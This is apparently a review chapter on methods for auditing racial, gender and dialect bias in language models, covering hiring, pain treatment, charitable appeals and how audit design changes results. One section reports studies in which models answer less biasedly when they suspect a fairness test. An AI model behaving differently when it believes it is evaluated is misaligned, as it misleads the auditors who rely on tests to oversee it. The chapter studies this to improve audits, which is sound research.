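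GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Nine of the others significantly favoured Black names, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points.

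Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. The later models' results are fairly consistent, but only one model represents the earlier generation, so its result may be due as much to that model's peculiarities as to its date.

They also compare GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap with those that field experiments have found among employers. The gaps are similar in percentage points, but the employers' gap is much larger relative to the share of applicants who succeeded. Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers called back about 8% of applicants, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that White names got 50% more callbacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of candidates, so those with White names advanced only about 2% more often. Its gap is easier to see in the rejection rates, which were roughly 8% for candidates with White names and 10%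 for those with Black names.

A model's decisions can be unstable even when the gap is small. GPT-OSS 120B gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the differences almost cancelled out. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treat the answers as fixed. Other experiments have found that answers can still vary at that setting, so some of these differences may have occurred even if the names had stayed the same.

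### Politicians, countries and companies

Hiring audits use invented applicants, about whom a model has learned only what their names suggest. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, applied the same logic to real entities about which models have learned a good deal. They took the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and inserted each into about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a government is credible or a company has broken regulations.

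GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences so that the correct label would be clear whatever name appeared in them. One describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for verification. The correct label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. Sixteen open-weight models labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, using four versions of the prompt. This produced about 1.9 billion data points, each one model's response to one name in one sentence. They amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because the same sentences and models recur throughout.

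The score uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible labels. Each label k has a weight w_k, which is positive if the label is favourable and negative if it isn't. The raw score for a name in a sentence is the average weight, s = Σ_k w_k p_k, where p_k is the probability of label k. The researchers then subtract the mean score μ of all names in that sentence and divide by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

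δ = (s − μ) / σ

A name's overall score is the average of δ over sentences and tasks. In an invented example, "credible" has a weight of 1 and "not credible" a weight of −1. A model gives "credible" a probability of 4% for Sweden, so s is 0.04 − 0.96, or −0.92. If countries average −0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.02, Sweden's δ is +2, which is very high. Yet the model would label Sweden "not credible" almost every time, like every other country. The score can detect small, regular preferences but does not measure how often a name would change a decision.

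Sweden had the highest average score of any country (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern (+0.55) scored well above Donald Trump (−0.87). The averages for political groups were much closer together, at +0.04 for the centre and left and −0.05 for the right and far right. Women scored higher than men. Western companies scored slightly higher than those from the Global South, and defence and pharmaceutical companies scored below average.

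Some results depended on the task. Israel had positive scores on three tasks but scored −0.43 on breaches of international law. The language of the prompt affected the size of the differences but seldom their direction, and models did not favour a country when prompted in its own language. China scored lower in Chinese than in English, and Russia scored lower in Russian than in English.

Sentences written by a model may not behave like real ones, so Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement on news reports, social media posts and other texts written by people. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, scores from the real and synthetic texts had correlations between 0.74 and 0.98. This is strong evidence that the synthetic sentences behave like real ones, though somewhat weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.1 also rewrote real sentences containing details that could reveal the subject.

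Some of these differences may not deserve to be called bias. The researchers gave Emily and Lakisha equal qualifications, whereas Sweden and North Korea have different records. A reader who knows those records might reasonably trust a favourable report about one country more than about the other. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect something like knowledge of the world. They consider it a fault for a model to rely on that knowledge because the sentence already contains enough evidence. That argument is convincing for a program that labels texts, such as one that sorts earnings reports by risk, but less convincing for an assistant asked which government to believe.

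### Advice on treating pain

In the United States, doctors have long treated pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models do the same. The larger of their two studies covered 17 models in 24 configurations, for instance with and without reasoning. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, among others.

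The models read short medical cases and returned a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. Six cases were new, and clinicians had written another 50 for an earlier dataset called Q-Pain. Each case appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of race (Black, White, Hispanic or Asian) and sex (male or female). In one condition, the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. In the other, the patient's name implied both, and the Q-Pain cases also indicated sex through pronouns. Young and Matthews compared the responses for every other patient with those for the White man in the same case.

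The larger study included 1,386 such comparisons. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Twenty-five were significant at the usual 5% level, but none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Six remained significant under a less strict correction, applied within each configuration separately, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

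A difference that isn't significant may still be large if the study is too small to detect it. Young and Matthews therefore also asked which differences their data could rule out. For pain ratings, they could rule out differences of more than one point, and on the Q-Pain cases, differences of more than about a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the smaller study, which covered four models and six cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible. On the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out a difference of more than 10 points in how often an opioid was offered in all but nine of the 238 comparisons.

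The researchers also measured a noise floor, which is how often an answer changes when the prompt stays the same. When names were the cue to the patient's identity, Ministral 3's decision on strong opioids differed in 16% of pairs of responses to the same prompt and in 19% of pairs where the patient changed. Without the noise floor, an auditor might have attributed the full 19% to the patient's identity.

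Gemma 3 rated White men's pain slightly lower than that of each of the seven other groups, but the difference came almost entirely from one of the two White male names. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not formally test this contrast, but it suggests that if Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the effect of one name could have been mistaken for racial bias.

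An early version of the test had a more basic flaw because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models repeated every time. These models treated all groups equally because they weren't assessing anyone's pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

Differences between models were much larger than any difference between patients. Gemma 3 recommended the higher opioid dose for the White man in 6% of its responses, while the small Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial service ran it at full precision than when it ran in compressed form on the researchers' own computer, though the two set-ups also differed in software. A hospital's choice between these systems would affect its patients' treatment far more than the names in the test did,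 and an audit of one set-up may not apply to another of the same model.

### Audits that disagree

Published audits have reached conflicting results on whether language models discriminate against Black or female applicants. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, sorted eight earlier audits of hiring and similar decisions by the direction of bias they found. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found that models penalised them, and two had mixed results.

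Some of the largest audits found penalties. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), An and colleagues audited leading models with more than 360,000 résumés and found that the models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that retrieve the résumés most similar to a job description, and the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

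Other audits have found gaps in the opposite direction. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models produce 17,280 ratings of applicants for a loan, a job and a flat. The prompt stated each applicant's race, sex, age group, citizenship and education. In hiring, Black applicants scored 1.14 points higher than White ones on a scale of 0 to 100, and women scored 0.37 points higher than men. The title refers to the gap of 3.66 points between White men without degrees and Black women with them. The degree, which an employer might have good reason to value, was worth 2.13 points on average and accounts for more than half of that gap.

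Audits of gender alone also produce different results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites one study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and another in which nearly all of 22 models favored women. Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men throughout. Some studies find hardly any bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage and found none significant after correction.

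The age of the models explains at most part of this. It is consistent with the difference Gao and colleagues report between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors, but Lukk notes that researchers who tested only GPT-3.5 also reached different conclusions.

Some of the audits only appear to disagree, because they measured different decisions. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men, while Keita and colleagues found that the same model, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions. Both findings can be true, since a model may be more likely to select women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. Lukk describes a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues that found both patterns in one audit. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred female names when choosing among candidates, but assigned women lower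 salaries than equally qualified men.

Whether GPT-4o mini is biased against women therefore depends on the decision being audited, so auditors should report the decision as well as the model. Even audits of the same decision can produce different results, partly because they present applicants in different formats and signal group membership in different ways.

### What equal treatment establishes

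An audit that finds no gap shows that the average decision hardly changed for the names, tasks and settings tested. The significance of that result depends first on whether the test could have revealed a gap. According to *Beyond the Name* (2026), most of the models in one résumé audit shortlisted every candidate, so no group could do better than another. Nine of Young and Matthews' 17 configurations on the Q-Pain cases likewise offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. Auditors can avoid this problem by including weaker applicants. Yashwant and colleagues add candidates who don't fit the job at all, which also shows whether a name ever helps an unqualified person get through.

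An average near zero can also hide large effects on individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) added Indian names to résumés and found no significant link between the type of surname and the score. But DeepSeek scored the same orthopaedic surgeon 30 as Rahul Damor, whose surname is associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes, and 70 as Rahul Tiwari. In another case, a different model gave the higher score to the surname from a group covered by India's affirmative action, scoring Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and some of the difference may be noise. Still, losing 40 points for no good reason is unfair to an applicant, even if someone from another group lost as many.

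Matched-pair audits also miss disparities that arise because real applicants differ in ways that correlate with sex and race. For example, a model might reject everyone with a career break of more than a year and invite everyone else. Changing the name never changes its decision, so a matched-pair audit finds no gap. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 10% of the men and 30% of the women have taken such a break, the model invites 900 men and 700 women. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that US guidelines use as a warning sign of discrimination. An audit of real applicants' records, like those New York City requires, would reveal this difference. Matched pairs would then show whether the model was responding to sex or to the career breaks, which the records alone could not.

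A model's decision also differs from an employer's. Keita and colleagues' simulation had no particular vacancy, budget or pool of competitors. A score affects people only through a decision rule, which can erase a gap or magnify it. The models in Chupilkin's study gave job applicants an average of 94.7 points. An advantage of 1.14 points would probably make no noticeable difference to an employer who interviews everybody above 80, but one who interviews the top five out of several hundred might choose almost entirely on such differences. A recruiter may then overrule the list or follow it without thinking. *Can AI Judge You?* recommends testing the model and the decision rule together, for the specific job.

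A system can treat groups equally and still be bad at its task. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would show no gap between groups on average, but it would ignore qualifications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that researchers have studied differences in selection rates much more than the quality of the selections. They built sets of résumés in which one candidate is known to be better qualified for a given job, so an auditor can check whether the model selects that candidate.

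## How the design of an audit changes its result

Lukk suspected that differences in design explain much of the disagreement between published audits, and tested this by giving the same models the same requests in several formats.

### One set of appeals, several formats

Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real campaigns from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Each appeal appeared under several names, each signalling one of four races and one of two sexes. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

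| Compared with White claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (could be chance) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The models rated Asian claimants higher but ranked them lower. Both effects are tiny. The ranking gap of 0.067 places equals losing one place in about one list out of fifteen.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. The appeals in a transparent bundle were identical except for the names, while those in a disguised bundle described different troubles. Lukk rotated the names in the disguised bundles so that each group appeared equally often with each trouble. When a transparent bundle varied race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time, although Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of cases. With disguised bundles, equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap rose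 from $36 to $121 between White claimants and other groups, and from $25 to $102 between men and women.

Lukk concludes that audits with near-identical applications understate the disparities models produce in more realistic conditions. That may be true, but the $121 average gap probably overstates the effect of the names. It averages the size of each gap regardless of which group gained, so random differences add to it instead of canceling out. Amounts vary far more when the appeals describe different troubles, so some gap would appear even if the names had no effect. A control with varied appeals but names from a single group would show how much of the $121 is noise.

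### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran included such a control when they looked for Lukk's reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each field and put 40 names on each profile. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered most of the study's 40,726 requests about these profiles. They rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants, with ties allowed. The ranking bundles were of four kinds:

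- Transparent: one application under four names, one for each race.
- Irrelevant detail: one application under four names from the same group, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods.
- Disguised: four applications of different quality, with one name for each race.
- Placebo: four applications of different quality, with names from the same group.

The models tied all four applicants in every transparent bundle, so only the disguised bundles could reveal a preference in ranking.

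Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 comparisons, which covered four groups and three formats in each field, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names than for White ones, a gap about half the size of Lukk's and barely distinguishable from chance. The shares of Black and White applicants shortlisted differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

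Vohra and Ravikiran chose one main test in advance: whether the Black–White gap in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. It did not. This was an odd choice of test, because Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black ones. The other groups showed no reversal either, though the margins of error were wide. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. The gaps pointed the same way as Lukk's, but both could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something about charitable appeals. It may also appear only when a model has to put claimants in strict order, since they allowed ties.

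### What a null result can rule out

Like Young and Matthews, Vohra and Ravikiran asked how large a difference their study could have missed. One of their checks was to plant disparities, which means adding differences of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers them. They did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
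| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted differences. Its estimates of the two smaller ones were close but could not exclude zero, and Lukk's effects were about that size. Planting differences in the rankings also tests only the statistics, and doesn't show whether the names affected the models' rankings.

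A stronger check was an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and tests whether the data exclude anything larger. The gap counts as equivalent to zero if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 places, the size of Lukk's Asian penalty. Their first sample of 150 hiring bundles was too small, with an interval that reached 0.174. They collected 600 more bundles, and the combined estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027:

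0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

This excludes a Black–White gap as large as 0.067 in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 0.067, and the null result is nearly uninformative for those two fields. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra bundles after seeing the first result, which makes the hiring finding somewhat weaker than if they had planned the test from the start.

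### Choosing a candidate and writing about one

Ratings and rankings are both judgements about an applicant, and audits that ask for other kinds of output differ more. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. Eight detected bias. The other two were well-known question sets that most models now answer neutrally nearly every time.

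The direction of the gender bias depended on the test. When models had to choose between a man and a woman who were equally qualified for a job, they tended to pick the woman. When they described people in various jobs or decided whom a pronoun referred to, they tended to follow gender stereotypes. Mistral Large gave the most stereotyped answers of the ten models on the pronoun test but showed no preference in the hiring test, where Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose.

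The tests also produced different rankings of the models by bias. Guey and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they show no agreement. W was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings.

One explanation for the disagreement is that leading models are too similar to rank. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models, whose differences should have been easier to see. Some tests then became more consistent between the two halves of their questions, but the rankings from different tests still didn't agree. They take this as evidence that the tests measure different things. However, at least four of the six tests in that comparison were still unreliable, and unreliable tests would disagree even if they measured the same thing. The split between tests where models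 choose and tests where they write is better evidence, because noise would not produce a split by format.

The number of candidates a model assesses at once can change an audit's result. Rozado (2026), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but treated men and women almost equally when assessing résumés one at a time.

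### Order and wording

Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order of candidates in their disguised bundles so that every group appeared equally often in every position. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That was about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could have mistaken the advantage of position for a preference for White applicants.

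Rotating the order of candidates keeps position from skewing an audit's results, but it doesn't remove the effect of position on real applicants. If an employer lists candidates alphabetically when it sends them to a model, Adams will usually appear before Zhang, and an audit that averages over all positions will miss the advantage this brings. To measure that advantage, the auditor would have to test the order the employer really uses.

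Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw what looked like an even larger effect of wording, but it came from a mistake in their own design. With one rewording of the instructions, applicants with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. However, the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications paired with White names. Once every application appeared equally often with each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names, and the effect of the rewording vanished. Researchers can easily make this error whenever they run an extra check on only part of their material.

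Auditors can also use rewording to measure noise. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied audits that find lower stereotype scores when test questions are translated from English. All ten models scored lower in each of the seven other languages. To compare this drop with noise, Kumar measured how much scores changed when the English questions were reworded, and planted known shifts to check that the method would detect them. The drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording for Hindi, Korean and Swahili. Even in those languages, a lower average did not show that a model was fairer, because scores on individual questions stayed as far from neutral as they were in English.

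### Names, labels and conversations

Most of these audits signal race with a name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with three other cues in 14.8 million prompts. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on race or sex. The name cue was a note in the model's "memory" giving the user's name, such as Tyrone. The second cue was an explicit label, a note describing the user as a Black male. The third was an earlier conversation between a model and a real user from the same demographic group, and the fourth was a translation of the question into African American English.

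For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. If all cues for one group had the same effect, these shifts would be closely correlated.

| Cues for the same race | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
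| Conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Shifts for Black and White users who received the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, while shifts for the same group under different cues had an average correlation of only 0.66. Part of this is expected, because a memory note changes the prompt for both groups, and if the note itself changes the answers, the two groups' shifts will look alike.

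More importantly, the choice of cue can reverse the direction of a gap. The study covered three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one pair of cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions that chance could not easily explain. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority may not be right, but an auditor needs more than one cue to see the disagreement.

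Tonneau and colleagues found two reasons for it. The first is that cues differ in how clearly they signal race to a model. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. This is another possible explanation for Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, since they used only names and did not measure whether their models associated those names with race.

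Cues to a user's identity also change other features of the prompt. A past conversation makes the prompt longer, and dialect changes its grammar. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. OLMo 2 seems to have responded to the form of the sentences without connecting them to race, though any worse advice that resulted would be just as harmful to the user.

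### Covert cues

One of the best-known results in this field concerns dialect. Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models. They gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked what a person who says such things is like. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans in fairly positive terms when a prompt named race openly, but still linked the dialect with negative traits. The contrast was especially sharp in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training seemed to improve what models said about race without changing how they responded to dialect.

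Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts, including whether the person described was hireable. The share of yes answers was about 3 percentage points higher when the person had a Black name instead of a White one, but about 31 points lower when a self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English. Both differences were in the same direction for all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors check most often but not the less visible one.

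However, dialect changes the writer's apparent identity and may also make a self-introduction seem informal, and a model might mark down any informal application. Adding informal texts in standard English would help separate the effect of informality from that of identity. Törnberg's dialect test also uses only 15 introductions. The study produced them by applying a list of grammatical features, and real speakers may use fewer of these features at once.

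Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favorably when they saw each tweet separately, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gap in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's finding, but both results can be true because their labels named the dialect, not the speaker's race.

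Covert cues don't always reveal more than open ones. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a disparity in their audit of pain treatment that explicit labels would hide. They found no such disparity, and the six results that favoured Black patients all came from prompts that stated race openly.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that identifies a prompt as a bias test may answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. To see whether models could identify such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked this both as a multiple-choice question, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the options, and as an open-ended question.

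| Bundle | Applicants tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 0% | 74% | 5% |

In the multiple-choice version, the models labelled most disguised bundles as fairness tests. They also chose that label for 74% of placebos, which contain no comparison between groups, so offering the option seems to have prompted the answer. When they answered in their own words, they hardly ever described a disguised bundle as a fairness test. Neither version shows whether a model had considered the purpose while it was ranking the applicants.

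The tied bundles complicate Lukk's explanation of equal splitting. Lukk suggested that models split money equally because they recognise an audit, or because the prompt resembles bias tests from their training. Equal shares may also simply be right when claimants have the same need. Lukk argued that the behaviour was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally between people whose troubles had different causes. But the cause of someone's trouble can seem relevant to who deserves help in a way that a hobby can't. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every bundle whose applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, just as they did with race. They also called those bundles fairness tests as often as they did the race bundles, so it remains unclear whether they recognised a test or just treated otherwise identical applications the same way.

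*Value Leakage* (2026), which examines whether a model's own values sway its answers, gives more direct evidence that a model's answers can change when it believes it is being tested. In one experiment, the researchers began each prompt with a sentence stating that it was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. Without the sentence, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test, though Kimi and Qwen models often seemed to suspect one. The experiment does not show how often ordinary audits make models suspect a test, because those audits give much weaker hints.

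### Auditing how a model treats its user

Disguised bundles look more like real work than transparent ones, but they still test how the model evaluates somebody else, and most people use a chat assistant for themselves. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes "situated interaction auditing", which tests how a model treats the person typing by keeping the request the same and changing signals about the user. These signals may be a name, a writing style, or a stated identity such as "I go to church". Some assistants now store information about users between sessions, so a signal given once could affect many later answers.

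Abeliuk and colleagues ask auditors to choose signals that real users would give, test them in combination, and follow longer conversations where possible. They also recommend measuring several features of each response, because advice can be vaguer or less encouraging for some users even when it contains no decision an auditor could count.

In a trial of the method, three models gave advice in Spanish on nine subjects. Each prompt opened with a Chilean name that suggested the user's gender and, in some prompts, social status. Most differences were small and not significant. The clearest was in GPT-4o mini's advice about employment, which was about half a standard deviation warmer in tone for high-status names. For low-status names, it contained more hedging and more emphatic words. Qwen 2.5's employment advice was warmer for low-status names, and the newer Qwen 3.6's showed no significant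 difference in tone.

Employment stood out only after the researchers had looked at nine subjects and many measures. They did not correct for all of them together, so the result needs to be replicated. The trial was also less realistic than the method requires, since it used single questions and few people begin a request by giving their full name. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that greater realism makes it harder to tell what a model responded to, because natural cues convey more than race or sex.

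### Two readings of the disagreement

One response to these conflicts is to treat bias as a property of a model in a particular use. On this view, GPT-5.2 has no general level of gender bias. It has one tendency when choosing between two candidates and another when describing a nurse, and an audit of one is not evidence about the other. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly argue that passing an audit in one format does not certify a model for another.

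The alternative is that a model has an underlying disposition, such as a bias against people who write in a certain dialect, and that audits detect it with varying accuracy. Audits would then disagree because of weak cues, small samples and models that respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Better audits should produce results that agree more closely.

If a model has a general disposition towards bias, reliable audits in different formats should agree on which models are most biased, and one audit's result should help predict another's. Training a model to be fairer in one format should also reduce its bias in others. If bias instead depends on how the model is used, reliable audits will continue to disagree, and training will mainly reduce bias in the format it targeted. Hidden representations of race inside a model could also be evidence of a general disposition.

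In a small version of the training test, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same scores to dialect and standard English tweets when it rated them separately. The gap in scores shrank for about half of the traits in separate ratings, but results were mixed when the model compared tweets side by side. This only weakly supports the view that bias is a property of how a model is used, because the training didn't work consistently even in the format it was designed for.

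Other results suggest that some dispositions are real. In Lukk's study, people who had been laid off received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their trouble. The second group received $691 more than people whose trouble had a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking. This order held across models and formats, so a strong tendency can persist when the format changes. The effects of names were several times smaller and far less stable.

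Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found a similarly durable pattern when models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in every run over 13 months. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares this preference. But every run used the same kind of task, so the results show that the models agree on that task, without showing whether the preference holds in other formats. When Guey and colleagues had models choose between a candidate from an elite background and one from a working-class background, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. The two results are compatible if models treat an elite degree as a qualification and an elite background as an unfair advantage, but then neither result measures a general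 attitude to social class.

On present evidence, the reaction to dialect looks most like a disposition, since it appears with several kinds of text and across many models. The effects of names on hiring seem to depend more on the set-up. An auditor can't safely assume either result will hold in another set-up, because even a lasting disposition can change in size. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite universities had fallen to about four fifths of its original size.

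## What an output is evidence of: training data, tuning, instructions or the user

In Facchini's audit, a model's preference for elite universities weakened within a year, though the model's name stayed the same. The provider may have retrained the model or changed something in the system around it, and we can't tell which from the investment decisions alone. Scholars have the same problem whenever they try to explain a pattern. If the nurse is a woman in every story, the reason may be the web text the model learned from, later tuning, an instruction that users never see, or the researcher's own wording.

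Training data, tuning, instructions and the user each tend to leave a different sign in a model's output. Several of the tests for these signs use a base model, which is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained.

| Possible source | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The base model shows the pattern too | Run the base model; search the training text, if it is public |
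| Post-training | The pattern appears or grows after tuning | Compare the base and tuned versions |
| System prompt | The pattern starts suddenly, or only in the app | Send the same prompt through the programming interface |
| Filter | Refusals follow certain words, whatever the meaning | Keep the meaning and change the words |
| Retrieval | Answers change with the news | Switch the search tool off |
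| Sampling chance | The pattern comes and goes between runs | Repeat the prompt |
| Researcher's wording | A paraphrase removes the pattern | Reword the prompt in several ways |

Suppose a superior overrules the nurse in 45 of 100 stories from a chat app. The researcher sends the same request through the programming interface, without the app's system prompt, and gets 43, so the system prompt is an unlikely source of the pattern. The base model continues the line "A nurse in Leeds started the late shift" with such a scene in only 15 of 100 texts, which suggests that the pattern comes from post-training. But base models often drift off topic and never finish a story, so there are fewer chances for a superior to appear. Giving the base and post-trained models the same first page to continue would be a fairer comparison.

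### A watermark with a documented source

The imitation Shutterstock watermark in the clips that de Seta generated for *Latent China* has an unusually clear origin in the model's training data. No prompt requested the mark and every clip contained it, so neither the wording of the prompts nor chance is a good explanation.

Alibaba's web page for the model doesn't mention the watermark, but its researchers' technical report names the training sets. One was WebVid, a set of ten million captioned video previews from Shutterstock. The other was a much larger set of captioned images, which the developers added because training on videos alone would have narrowed what the model could depict. De Seta concludes that the model learned the watermark as the most defining feature of its training videos.

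This explanation is convincing because Shutterstock's watermark is so specific. A model could hardly learn to draw it from anything except Shutterstock's material, and the documents confirm that this model was trained on plenty of it. Without the documents, a viewer could have guessed that the training data included stock footage, but not that the footage came from WebVid.

De Seta has less support for attributing the nuclear families in every clip of a "Chinese family" to biases in the datasets. Stock footage may well be the source, but the families could also come from the image set or from the component that interprets the prompts, which Alibaba took from an existing model. A good first step in finding the source would be to look at the WebVid clips whose captions mention Chinese families.

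### Grok and the changed instruction

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. Musk had often promoted the claim, which the South African government strongly denies. One of the questions was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot outputs usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

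Grok raised the subject whatever people asked, so their wording wasn't the cause. It also did so far too often for chance. Pretraining data alone couldn't explain the sudden start. That left a new instruction, a quick round of tuning, or a search tool that was returning posts on the subject, and the outputs weren't enough to tell which.

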